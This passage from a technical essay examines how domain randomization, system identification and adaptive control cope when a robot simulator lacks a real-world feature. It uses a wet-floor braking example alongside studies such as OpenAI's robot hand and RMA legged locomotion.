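**The cue appears but does not predict grip.** Suppose instead that half the simulated floors are glossy and grip as well as the others. A robot that slows down on a shiny floor after finding that it grips loses time and gains nothing, so training pushes it towards ignoring the shine. The result may be harder to detect than behaviour that training leaves undetermined. Several policies trained in this simulator would probably all keep driving across a glossy floor, so a rule that stops the robot when their actions differ would give no warning.

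Engineers often want this kind of indifference, as Tobin and colleagues did when they randomized colours and textures. It should do harm only when the randomized appearance is informative in the real world, as when shine indicates that a floor is wet. This is an inference from the training objective, not an experimental result. A direct test would be to train one policy with random gloss and another with gloss tied to friction, then run both on a floor with a wet patch.

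### The wet floor under randomization

The robot moves at 5 m/s, and it needs 2.1 m to stop on the dry floor and 12.7 m on the wet one. To keep the arithmetic simple, each training episode uses a friction value of either 0.6 or 0.1 for the whole corridor.

A policy without memory cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one before it brakes, so it has to begin the same way on both. A cautious policy starts braking 12.7 m before every line, at 0.98 m/s², which is low enough for the wet floor. It always stops at the line, but on a dry floor it takes 5.1 seconds to cover a stretch that the ideal policy covers in 3.0.

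Whether training produces this cautious policy or one that always brakes late depends on how often the simulated floor is slippery. If one episode in ten is slippery, caution adds 2.1 seconds to each of the other nine. The cautious policy scores better on average only if overshooting on the slippery floor is penalized by the equivalent of at least about 19 seconds more than stopping correctly there. With a milder penalty, the best policy brakes late and slides past the line in every slippery episode.

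A policy with memory does better in the simulator. It brakes briefly early in the corridor and infers the friction from how sharply the robot slows. Friction never changes within a simulated episode, so the estimate holds until the end. If the floor grips well, the robot can safely wait to brake until it is 2.1 m from the line.

The policy that scored better in simulation would overshoot the line in a real corridor that is dry at first and wet from 5 m before the line onwards. The robot would measure a friction of 0.6 on the dry floor, continue at full speed and start braking 2.1 m from the line, when it is already on the water. It would cross the line at 4.6 m/s and stop more than 10 m beyond it. The cautious policy would stop at the line, because it never brakes harder than the wet floor allows.

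A robot that responded to the shine of the patch ahead could brake hard over the last 1.3 m of dry floor, enter the water at 3.1 m/s and stop exactly at the line. It would lose no time in dry corridors. Randomization can produce the cautious policy or the one with memory, depending on the penalty and on whether the robot has a memory, but training in this simulator does not favor the policy that uses the shine.

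### Wider ranges and automatic curricula

Some failures that look like missing features are probably due to poor randomization ranges, because the choice of ranges can change performance a lot. Engineers might fix these failures by randomizing more or by letting a program choose the ranges. Vuong and colleagues built a program that trains a policy, scores it in the target environment, adjusts the mean and variance of the randomization distribution, and repeats. They tested it on a simulated one-legged hopper and a simulated walker, with a second physics simulator standing in for the real world. Compared with a default distribution, the tuned one raised performance by an average of 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker.

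The program could adjust only masses, damping and gravity, a total of nine numbers for the hopper and fifteen for the walker. It could measure success in the target environment directly, but could respond only by changing those numbers. Distributions fitted to recorded motion have the same limit.

An automatic curriculum, which widens the ranges or changes the mix of worlds as the policy improves, has the same limitation. The argument about ignored cues holds for every distribution over ξ, so it holds at each stage of the curriculum.

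Correlated parameters could be an exception. Vuong and colleagues' distribution treated the parameters as independent, but they suggest richer distributions that capture correlations. Suppose a search over such distributions showed that robots do better in reality when glossy simulated floors are also slippery. Step 2 would then fail, and the shine would become worth using. Tuning would recover part of the missing feature, but only because the simulator already had settings for both gloss and friction. The glossy floors would still be slippery throughout, since this simulator cannot make a slippery patch.

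Wider ranges also have a drawback, even when the real world is in the family. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions and many worlds. The first action gives a reward of 0.5 per step in every world, while the second gives less than 0.25 in the ordinary worlds and 1 in a single rare world. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and there are 404 ordinary worlds. Trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in each ordinary world, or over 101 in total, while the most the agent can gain over the first action in the rare world is 50. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries the second action, and if the real world is the rare one, the agent loses 0.5 at every step. With a visible cue for the rare world, the agent could switch actions without having to experiment.

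More recent theory gives randomization better guarantees, but for a narrower class of problems. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study machines whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. Engineers run N experiments on the real machine, estimate its parameters, and randomize over a region around the estimate that contains the true values with high probability. The performance gap between the resulting controller and the optimal one then shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the best rate any method can achieve as the data grow. In their simulations, randomization also stabilized the system with fewer experiments than a controller designed for the estimate alone.

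The region shrinks as data arrive, so this is hardly an argument for very wide ranges. The paper's analysis could not rule out that, with a broad distribution, the controller does well in most worlds and very badly near the true one. Fujinami and colleagues state that their setting assumes realizability. They also describe robustness to a misspecified model as a key explanation for the success of randomization in robotics, but leave the theory of it to future work. Their theory therefore doesn't prove that randomization works when the model is wrong, or that it fails.

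Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, also need to assume that a single controller can stabilize every sampled system. They note that this can hold when the systems differ little. It fails, for example, if the state grows by 10% per step without control and the family includes one motor that pushes forwards and another wired in reverse. Any fixed linear rule that stabilizes the first makes the state grow even faster with the second. A controller with memory could find out which motor it has, but the fixed rules in this theory cannot, and widening the range of sampled systems only makes the problem worse.

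### Penalizing disagreement between simulated worlds

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", presents a more careful form of randomization. It separates the reward for doing the task from a cost for unsafe events, and requires the real cost to stay below a limit. Ordinary randomization checks the limit only against the average cost in simulation, which can be lower than the real cost.

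In their example, action 1 leads to a profitable but hazardous state 60% of the time in every simulated world, and action 2 does so 50% of the time. In reality the figures are 70% and 60%, and the safety limit corresponds to 60%. Domain randomization picks action 1, which is within the limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality. No choice of μ helps, because every simulated world has the same error.

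SPiDR adds a margin for such errors. At each step of training, the program predicts the next state from the present state and action, using several simulators with different parameters. It multiplies the variance of these predictions by a constant λ and adds the result to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ. As and colleagues prove that the policy is safe in the real world if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error.

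Disagreement is a fair stand-in for that error only if the real world has the same states, actions, reward and cost function as the simulators. The real dynamics must also be close to the average of the randomized worlds, the simulated next states must not be nearly identical anywhere, and the constant λ must be large enough. The recommended procedure is to start with a high λ on the real machine and lower it as long as safety holds.

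In a fairly direct test of missing physics, the team trained a simulated race car without tyre forces or detailed motor dynamics, then tested it in a simulator that had both. Ordinary randomization broke the safety limit, and still did when the throttle range in training was widened from 0.4–0.6 up to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR also trained without tyre forces but stayed within the limit. It met the limit on a real race car and a real four-legged Go1 too, where ordinary randomization violated it. On the real car, the ordinary policy often overshot its target, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly.

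That counts partly against the claim that randomization can't make up for something the simulator leaves out. A plausible explanation is that the omitted tyre forces matter most in fast, abrupt manoeuvres, where the simulated cars already behave differently because their throttle settings differ. A policy that avoids those manoeuvres limits the effect of both the missing forces and the differences between cars.

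The same could happen on the wet floor. Because the simulated robots have different friction values, they slow down at very different rates under hard braking but behave alike under gentle braking at 0.98 m/s². A large enough penalty would therefore favour the cautious policy, which is also safe on the wet patch. The robot would still not have learned what the shine means, and it would lose 2.1 seconds at every dry line.

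The ambulance case has no such overlap, because every simulator in the family predicts nearly the same uneventful next moment when the car drives on past a large white vehicle, whatever the car's friction or mass. The penalty for disagreement is therefore close to zero. The cost function also has no term for blocking an ambulance, and a larger λ would only make the car more hesitant where the simulators differ.

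## What system identification finds when a feature is missing

Unlike plain domain randomization, system identification uses recordings of the real world. If a robot keeps sliding on a wet patch, its logs will include the slides, but even a careful fit can only use them to adjust the values of parameters the simulator already has.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Engineers start with N recorded transitions. Each consists of a state s, the action a that the robot took, and the state s′ that followed. For given parameter values ξ, the simulator assigns a probability p_ξ(s′ | s, a) to each recorded outcome. Maximum likelihood picks the ξ that makes the recordings as a whole most probable, which is also the ξ that maximizes the average log-probability

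L_N(ξ) = (1/N) Σ log p_ξ(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all the recorded transitions. If the simulator predicts a single outcome plus bell-shaped noise of a fixed size, this amounts to minimizing the average squared error.

As the data grow, L_N approaches

L(ξ) = C − E[ D_KL( p_real(· | s, a) ‖ p_ξ(· | s, a) ) ].

Here C does not depend on ξ, and E is the average over the states and actions in the recordings. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero only when they are identical. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the simulator whose predictions come closest, on average, to what happened in the situations the robot recorded, though even that simulator's predictions may be very inaccurate.

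### When the family contains the real world

Fitting works very well under realizability. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses a method that combines system identification with domain randomization. The method fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters, with mean m and covariance Σ, to data recorded before training. The likelihood of a transition is its average probability over parameters drawn from this distribution. The method then trains a policy on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution.

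They proved that as the data grow, m converges to the true parameter values and Σ shrinks to zero. However small a region around the truth one chooses, the fitted distribution eventually places nearly all its probability there. The proof needs several conditions besides realizability:

- The simulator's probabilities vary continuously with the parameters and stay below a fixed ceiling.
- The search covers a closed, bounded range of parameter values.
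- Every candidate distribution gives every recorded transition a probability above some fixed minimum.
- Only the true parameters reproduce the real behaviour on the states and actions in the data.

The last condition fails if, for example, the robot never brakes hard during recording. Many friction values then explain the data equally well, and the fit converges to that set of values rather than to a single one. Fickinger and colleagues point out that no method could do better with such data.

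The minimum-probability condition can fail when the real robot does something that is impossible in the simulator. For example, a four-legged robot may shut down because a motor has overheated, but this has probability zero in a simulator whose motors never shut down. The paper offers a weaker condition that tolerates very small probabilities, but it doesn't allow events that are impossible in the simulator to recur in the data.

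### When no member of the family is true

Much of the argument holds even when realizability fails, which statisticians call the misspecified case. Fickinger and colleagues note that the fit still converges to whatever maximizes L. More data reduce the random error in the estimate and bring it closer to the best available approximation, but that approximation may not be close to the truth.

The wet floor shows what such an approximation looks like. Suppose the robot records its deceleration at many points in the corridor, and that each recording gives one measurement of friction. On the dry floor the true value is 0.6, on the wet patch it is 0.1, and 10% of the samples come from the patch. The simulator has a single friction coefficient. With equal, bell-shaped errors, the maximum-likelihood value is the average:

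0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

With the fitted friction coefficient of 0.55, the predicted stopping distance from 5 m/s is 2.3 m. The real distances are 2.1 m on the dry floor and 12.7 m on the wet one, so the fitted value is wrong for both. On the dry floor the error is harmless, because a robot that starts braking 2.3 m before its line stops about 20 cm early. If the braking stretch is wet, the same robot crosses the line at 4.5 m/s and slides more than 10 m past it.

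The samples have a standard deviation of about 0.15 around the fitted value, nearly all of it from mixing the two floors. The usual 95% confidence interval for the friction is 0.52 to 0.58 with 100 samples and 0.547 to 0.553 with 10,000, and neither contains the friction of either floor.

The fitted friction also depends on where the robot drove. If half the samples came from the wet patch, the fitted friction would be 0.35 and the predicted stopping distance 3.6 m, even though the corridor is the same. Vereecken and colleagues described this weighting problem for merged states.

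Fitting a normal distribution instead of a single value represents the wet samples as spread, but it underestimates how common they are. If measurement error is negligible, the best fit has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The wet value of 0.1 is three standard deviations below the mean, so only about one simulated corridor in 740 is that slippery, compared with one in ten of the samples.

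Fickinger and colleagues say that the normal distribution is only a modelling choice. A distribution with two peaks would get the proportions right, giving nine in ten simulated corridors a friction of 0.6 and one in ten a friction of 0.1. But this is the same training set-up as in the randomization example, and it gives the robot no reason to watch for the shine.

### How much a wrong fit can cost

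An appendix to the same paper bounds the loss of performance when the real world lies outside the family. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real and the simulated distribution of the next state. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, so Δ = 0.01 means that no one-step prediction is off by more than one percentage point. For an episode of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, a policy π satisfies

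Gap_real(π) ≤ Gap_sim(π) + 2H²Δ.

Gap_sim is how far π falls short of the best policy in the fitted simulator, and Gap_real is the corresponding shortfall in the real world. The printed theorem has 4H²Δ, but its proof gives 2H²Δ.

The square arises because errors accumulate. After h steps, the real and simulated states may have drifted apart by an amount proportional to hΔ, and summing this over H steps gives a total proportional to H²Δ. The factor of 2 arises because the proof compares the real and simulated states twice, once for π and once for the best real-world policy.

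With H = 100 and Δ = 0.01, even the smaller penalty is 200. The highest possible total reward is 100, so the bound provides no information. A more careful version of the same argument lowers the penalty to 99, which hardly helps. For the printed proof to guarantee a penalty of at most 10, Δ would have to be at most 0.0005. These are worst-case figures, and a policy may do well in a simulator with much larger errors, but engineers can't use the result to know that in advance.

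The fit also minimizes a different error from the one the bound uses. Fickinger and colleagues write that under misspecification the penalty converges to the best approximation error the family can achieve. That seems too generous, because maximum likelihood minimizes the average error over the recorded situations, while Δ is the largest error over all situations, including unrecorded ones. A small wet patch can determine Δ even if it barely changes the average.

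The theorem still assumes that the simulator and the real world share the same states and reward. It requires each simulator state and action to have a single real-world distribution of next states. The corridor has two, one for a wet floor and one for a dry floor, because the simulator's state doesn't include wetness. So the bound covers a simulator with wrong physics, but not one that merges situations the robot needs to distinguish or one that lacks a penalty for breaking a vase.

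### The simple machine

Statisticians who calibrate scientific models have studied this kind of false confidence for a long time. A toy problem from a 2014 paper by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan makes it easy to see, and O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives the numbers. A machine turns effort x into work y. The simulator assumes

y = βx,

where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine also loses some work to friction, and its output is

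ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

At very low effort the losses vanish and the true efficiency is 0.65. No value of β can reproduce the curve, because the simulator draws only straight lines. O'Hagan fitted β to noisy readings over three ranges of effort, with these results (the figure after ± is the standard deviation of the estimate):

| Range of effort | 11 readings | 31 readings | 91 readings | Unlimited readings |
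|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.529 ± 0.011 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

In the middle row, the true value is about three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 readings and more than six with 91, because the stated uncertainty shrinks while the estimate hardly moves. In the top row, the estimate from 31 readings happened to be close to the true value, and further data moved the estimate away from it. The estimates also differ across the three ranges, because losses grow with effort and the best straight line gets flatter.

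A wrong β may not matter until engineers use the simulator outside the conditions they recorded. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values people want to know, from tuning parameters, which they adjust only to make the model match the data. Most engineers would accept a physically wrong friction value in a robot simulator if the robot then behaved correctly.

O'Hagan's other example shows how wrong a fitted simulator can be outside the recorded conditions. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator's temperature curve has the right general shape, but its law of cooling is wrong. Fitted to 91 readings from the early warming phase, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0, when the real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. Using readings that extend past the peak brings the predicted peak temperature to 11.9, but makes the estimated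 rate of initial heating worse. Policies often leave the recorded conditions too, because training rewards them for finding faster or more efficient behaviour than engineers used to collect the data.

### Adding a term for the error

The standard statistical remedy is to admit that the simulator is wrong and include the error in the model. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed this in 2001. For the simple machine, each reading z becomes

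z = βx + δ(x) + noise,

where δ(x), the model discrepancy, is an unknown smooth curve that the data help to estimate.

This removes some of the false confidence. The estimate of β becomes much less certain, and more data no longer make it confidently wrong, though in O'Hagan's results it still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the recorded range become good and improve with more readings. With data from efforts of 0 to 4, for instance, the model predicts the output at 1.5 well. Far outside that range, the data provide no information about δ, so the predictions return to the straight line. The prediction at 6 is still acceptable, but predictions get worse as the effort increases further, and more readings below 4 don't help.

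The remaining problem is that data can't separate β from δ. For any value of β, the curve δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx reproduces the real machine perfectly, so even unlimited data would determine only the sum βx + δ(x). Separating the two requires outside knowledge. For this machine, O'Hagan suggests specifying that the losses are zero at zero effort and grow from there. But anyone who can specify this already has a fair idea of what the simulator leaves out.

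The simple machine is also an easier case than the wet floor. Its losses depend only on x, which the simulator includes, so a curve in x can describe them. In the corridor, the same speed and braking command lead to two different outcomes. A correction that depends only on speed and braking can at best remove the average error, and setting friction to 0.55 already makes that average zero. Learned corrections have the same limit if their only inputs are the simulator's own variables.

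*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) distinguishes "internal" from "external" discrepancy. Engineers can estimate internal discrepancy by experimenting on the simulator, for example by letting a constant vary over time or adding a little noise at each step. Letting friction vary along the corridor would be a worthwhile experiment of this kind. External discrepancy includes processes that the modellers left out or never knew about, and no experiment on the simulator can measure it. For example, engineers would learn nothing about ambulances from a driving simulator that omits them, even if they ran it a million times.

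### Controllers that keep fitting while they run

In the examples so far, a bad fit produces bad predictions. If the fitting continues while the machine is running, a bad fit can also make the machine unstable. Adaptive controllers fit in this way, adjusting their own settings as they compare the machine's behaviour with the intended behaviour. A failure of realizability is the same as unmodelled dynamics, which the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) defines as the case where "the plant model is not in the model set" (the plant is the machine under control).

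The best-known example is from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their controller assumes a plant with one state, its output y, which responds to the command u according to an equation of the form

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

The controller doesn't know the two numbers, −1 and 2, and has to adapt to them. In the actual plant, the command first passes through a fast component with two more states, v and its rate of change:

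dy/dt = −y + 2v, where d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u.

The plant's transfer function is 2/(s+1) · 229/(s²+30s+229). The extra states settle about fifteen times faster than y, so ignoring them seems reasonable.

The controller sets u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the target for the output y. It changes each gain, k_r and k_y, at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the signal that gain multiplies. In one simulation, r was constant at 2.0 and a small vibration, 0.5 sin 8t, disturbed the output. The output appeared to settle, but k_y kept drifting until the system became unstable. The same thing happened with r = 0 and a constant disturbance of 3.0.

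The drift occurs because the disturbance appears in both the error and the measured output. The product of two waves with the same frequency generally has a nonzero average, and the adaptation rule adds up that product over time. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and halving it makes the system last about four times as long.

In the one-state model, this drift would be harmless. With a constant r, any pair of gains with k_r = 0.5 − k_y brings the output to the right value, and the model is stable for every negative k_y. The real plant also reaches the right value along this line, but a standard stability calculation shows that it becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17. Nothing in the data would stop the drift before that point.

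Fast commands can destabilize the system through a different mechanism. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags the command by half a cycle, so corrections push the wrong way. When the command oscillated at this frequency, the gains and the output grew until the system became unstable. At 8 radians per second, the lag was smaller and the system remained stable.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded in an earlier report of the same title that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The published version was milder and accepted them where engineers could provide a safe backup controller. In a commentary printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström explained the failure differently. He argued that a constant command provides enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so the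 parameters could drift. Following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data", he recommended using commands that vary slowly and strongly enough to determine both parameters, or switching off adaptation when the data are uninformative.

According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), later researchers either required more informative commands or modified the adaptation rule. One modification, projection, keeps the gains within a set limit. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (2011), Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that projection keeps every signal bounded from any starting point, provided that engineers can measure the states of the modelled part and that the unmodelled part is mild enough relative to the limit. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues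 proved a similar result under any command for a class of plants that includes the 1985 example. Anderson, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), counts that example among several failures that theorists have since explained and learned to avoid.

This reply weakens any claim that a missing state must be added before a system is safe. Projection leaves the two fast states out of the model, and engineers need only a rough idea of how fast those states are to keep k_y well short of −17. But they have to get that idea from somewhere other than the fit. Bounded signals are also a modest goal, since a robot can slide 10 m past its line while its signals stay bounded.

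The 1985 result also applies less directly to robots that learn in simulators. Engineers usually fit the simulator once and then train a policy, so the fit and the robot's behaviour don't continually affect each other. Rohrs and colleagues show that a fit can drift without limit in directions the model treats as unimportant, but not that a policy trained in a badly fitted simulator will be unstable.

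### What the leftover errors reveal

One advantage of system identification over randomization is that it can produce evidence of its own failure. After fitting, engineers can subtract the simulator's predictions from the recorded outcomes. If the simulator is adequate, these residuals should look like measurement noise, with no pattern over time, speed, command or place. A residual test checks for such patterns.

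In the corridor, with friction fitted at 0.55, the residuals are about +0.05 on the dry floor and −0.45 on the wet patch. Their average is zero, so a test of the average does not detect a problem. But a plot of the residuals along the corridor shows a block of large negative values that no single friction coefficient can remove. An engineer who sees this has good reason to suspect that something is missing.

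The plot doesn't show what caused the pattern. Water, spilled oil and a polished tile could all produce the same block of residuals, though they look different in a camera image. A faulty sensor or a search range that excluded the right parameter value could also produce a pattern. Some real omissions leave residuals but don't change what the robot should do, so they aren't missing features. To find the cause, someone has to inspect the floor or compare the residuals with a variable that the simulator doesn't have, such as the brightness of the camera image.

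Clean residuals are weak evidence that the fitted parameters are right, because an effect missing from the model can be too small to notice in the data and still bias the estimates. O'Hagan remarks that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature in the simple machine. The uncertainties in the middle row of the table imply noise of roughly 0.25 per reading, while the best straight line is off by at most about 0.09 in that range. By a rough calculation, a standard test on 91 readings would miss the curve more often than not, but the estimate of β from the same readings is more than six standard deviations from the true value.

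A residual test also fails to detect a missing feature that never varied while the robot was recording. The fit gives a friction coefficient of 0.6 if the corridor was dry all week and 0.1 if it was wet all week, and in both cases the residuals contain only noise. Rare events can cause the same problem. If one encounter in a thousand involves the missing feature, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent encounters include no example of it.

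Short recordings may not reveal slow effects. A slowly warming motor moves its joint almost exactly as a cool one does, so adding temperature to the model barely improves a fit to a few seconds of joint motion. A more flexible model can also obscure a missing feature. If engineers estimate the noise level as part of the fit, the estimate can include the difference between wet and dry floor, and a test that ignores the order and location of the samples may then find nothing wrong.

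Testing the fitted simulator on conditions outside the fitting data, as the Shanghai team recommends, catches some of these cases. For O'Hagan's heated object, a few readings near the peak would expose the error. But someone still has to choose the new conditions by guessing what might matter, and engineers can compare only the quantities they record. If a car drives past an ambulance without pulling over, a well-fitted simulator predicts the car's speed and position correctly, and the residuals are the same as if it had passed a van.

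## How far random disturbances and memory can stand in for a missing feature

The best evidence against the claim comes from a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019. The simulator left out much of the hand's physics, so the team added random forces, noise and delays to the training and gave the policy a memory. The policy worked on the real hand and coped with disturbances that nobody had simulated. Researchers later had similar success with a walking robot. A policy can evidently do without some of the features its simulator lacks, so the question is which ones.

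### Random forces in place of missing physics

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. Tendons move the joints of the real hand, but in the simulator the motors turned the joints directly and all surfaces were perfectly rigid. The team considered the effects of tendons and deforming surfaces difficult or impossible to reproduce in this type of simulator.

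The simulation used several substitutes for missing features. It altered the motor commands to model backlash, the slack that a motor has to take up before a joint moves, and added noise to all commands. Each motor had a 50% chance of responding about 80 milliseconds late throughout an episode. The simulated position markers on the fingertips sometimes froze, because the real tracking system sometimes lost its markers. For everything else, the simulation pushed the block at random, about every 80 seconds in the calmest episodes and more than once a second in the roughest. A typical push was about a tenth of the block's weight along each axis and faded over several seconds.

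To find out which additions mattered, the team trained five policies and ran each of them ten times on the real hand.

| Training | Median number of targets in a row |
|---|---|
| All additions | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 |
| No substitutes for unmodelled effects | 2 |
| No additions | 0 |

Results for the full version ranged from 1 to 50, and each row covers only one policy, but a drop from 13 to 2 is unlikely to come from chance variation across ten trials.

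The team removed all the substitutes together, so this drop does not show that random pushes can replace missing physics. The backlash model tracks the slack in each joint at every moment, using amounts measured on the real hand. It added a state feature that the simulator had lacked, and the delay model added another. None of the five policies had these two models without the pushes, so the pushes may have contributed a lot or very little.

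Memory made a large difference too. Two policies without it reached medians of 3 and 3.5, against 13 for the policy with memory, although the team ran them at different times. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. In a simulator without randomization, policies with and without memory did equally well. Together, these results suggest that the policy used its memory to identify which simulated world it was in, as the theory of randomization predicts.

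Some failures involved effects unlike the random pushes. An edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole, which the simulator did not include, and the hand got stuck. A hole traps the edge in one place and resists harder when the fingers push harder, whereas the random pushes did not depend on the block's position. The hand also managed only a few rotations in a row with a sphere. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested that they had not randomized the rolling parameters, or that rolling objects are more sensitive to imperfections such as screw holes. If the rolling parameters were the cause, better ranges might have been enough, but no range of values would have added the holes.

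### The Rubik's Cube and the rubber glove

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues moved on to a harder object and replaced hand-picked parameter ranges with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens a range whenever the policy does well at its edge. They acknowledged that ADR does nothing for unmodelled effects: "Since they are not modeled, ADR cannot randomize them."

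Their answer was to let a random neural network interfere with the hand. At the start of each episode, the program created a network with random weights and fed it the positions of the fingertips and the cube. The network's outputs pushed and twisted the cube and altered the hand's commands. If a_robot is the policy's action and a_adv the network's, the simulated hand executed

a = (1 − α) a_robot + α a_adv,

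where α sets the strength of the interference. The weights stayed the same throughout an episode, so the interference could follow a pattern that a policy with memory might learn to counter. In transfers from one simulator to another, random networks worked better than networks trained to make the policy fail. Akkaya and colleagues thought this was because random networks are more diverse.

These networks take only variables that the simulator already has as inputs. They could imitate a joint that sticks in certain positions, but not one that starts to stick as its motor warms up, because motor temperature is not one of their inputs.

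In six of ten trials on the real hand, the best policy completed the equivalent of solving a cube that needs 15 face rotations. In two, it completed the equivalent of solving the hardest cubes, which need 26. Sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

The team then put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. Training had included none of this, but the hand could still turn the cube and rotate its faces. The team did not measure how much worse the hand performed, so the demonstration shows that such robustness is possible but not how reliable it is.

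Over 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube for the first time and about 4 seconds once it had adjusted to its surroundings. When the program disabled a random joint partway through, failures jumped and then declined, though the damaged hand never did as well as an intact one. Memory could also hurt performance. The policy was more likely to fail after a sudden change in the physical parameters than after the program wiped its memory, probably because it kept acting in ways that suited the old conditions.

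In the same work, the team reran the 2018 block policy and its median fell from 13 to 2, which makes the robustness look less general. The drop was presumably because both the hand and the simulation had changed. The 2018 policy trained without any substitutes for unmodelled effects had scored just as low. Wider randomization did help, since a new policy trained for months with automatically set ranges reached a median of 42.

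Akkaya and colleagues also improved the simulator. On the real hand, the way the last two joints of a finger share a movement depends on their current positions, but the 2018 simulator moved both by roughly the same amount. The team added a simulated tendon with pulleys and recalibrated the joint parameters. With a simplified cube, the median number of face rotations on the real hand rose from 5 to 15.5. Because the two changes were made together, the improvement cannot be credited to either one alone, but better modelling still helped even with randomization.

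Later researchers kept using random disturbances. *Isaac Gym* (2021), which presents a simulator for robot learning, adopted OpenAI's random pushes to represent unmodelled dynamics in its version of the hand task. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes training with noise on every action and with joint stiffness and damping between 0.3 and 3 times their default values. Aljalbout and colleagues caution that simple random noise does not reproduce how real disturbances are correlated in space and time. For example, a wet patch is slippery in the same place every time a robot crosses it.

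### Inferring hidden conditions from recent movement

A robot can also use its memory to estimate conditions it has no sensor for. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) presents one such method, rapid motor adaptation, for the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot that walked without a camera.

The walking policy first learns in a simulator, where it has access to 17 numbers that the real robot can't measure, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor. A network compresses these into eight numbers for the policy. A second network then learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. This is possible because the same command moves the legs differently on a slippery floor or under a heavy load. The estimates don't need to be physically accurate as long as they lead to the right movement.

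In simulated tests with somewhat wider ranges of conditions than in training, the adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary domain-randomized policy and 76.2% for a policy that received the true conditions. Estimating the 17 physical quantities directly gave a success rate of 56.5%.

To test the real robot, the team poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed in 90% of the runs. In one run the team analysed, it began to slip after about two seconds, the estimate changed in response, and the robot regained its rhythm. Friction in training went as low as 0.05 and changed during episodes, so the robot had practised slipping even though it had never encountered oil.

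The simulator had no sinking ground, vegetation or stairs. The robot nevertheless walked on sand and mud and through tall vegetation without a failure, and it got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials. It could also carry 12 kg, twice the largest payload in training. These results are good counterexamples to the claim that randomization can never make up for an absent feature. The robot probably succeeded because mud and grass hinder its legs much as the simulator's rough ground and heavy loads do, and it can respond to them in similar ways.

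Kumar and colleagues also reported that their robot, which can't see, sometimes fell at sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several of its legs at once. They concluded that a truly reliable walking robot needs vision as well.

### Widening the fitted distribution

System identification can partly compensate for a missing effect if it fits a range for each parameter instead of a single value. *DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) does this with a likelihood method much like the one Fickinger and colleagues analysed. It estimates the likelihood of a recorded movement by setting the simulator to the real starting state and repeating the commands with many sampled parameter values. If no single set of values can reproduce all the recordings, the best-fitting range is wider, and the policy trains across it. Tiboni and colleagues report that this compensated for an effect missing from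 their simulator.

The setting ε controls how much of the mismatch counts as sensor noise. If it is too low, the parameter ranges widen to account for every unmodelled effect and can become far too wide. If it is too high, the ranges shrink until the method is ordinary system identification. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising ε until the error between simulated and real movements stops falling appreciably.

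This widening helps in the corridor with the wet patch, but the robot can still fail to stop in time. A tenth of the friction samples there are 0.1 and the rest are 0.6. DROPO cuts off its distribution two standard deviations from the mean, so by a rough calculation the fitted friction values would run from 0.21 to 0.89. A policy cautious enough for the slipperiest of these floors would start braking 6.1 m before the line. If the whole braking stretch were wet, the robot would cross the line at 3.6 m/s, compared with 4.5 m/s using a single fitted value of 0.55.

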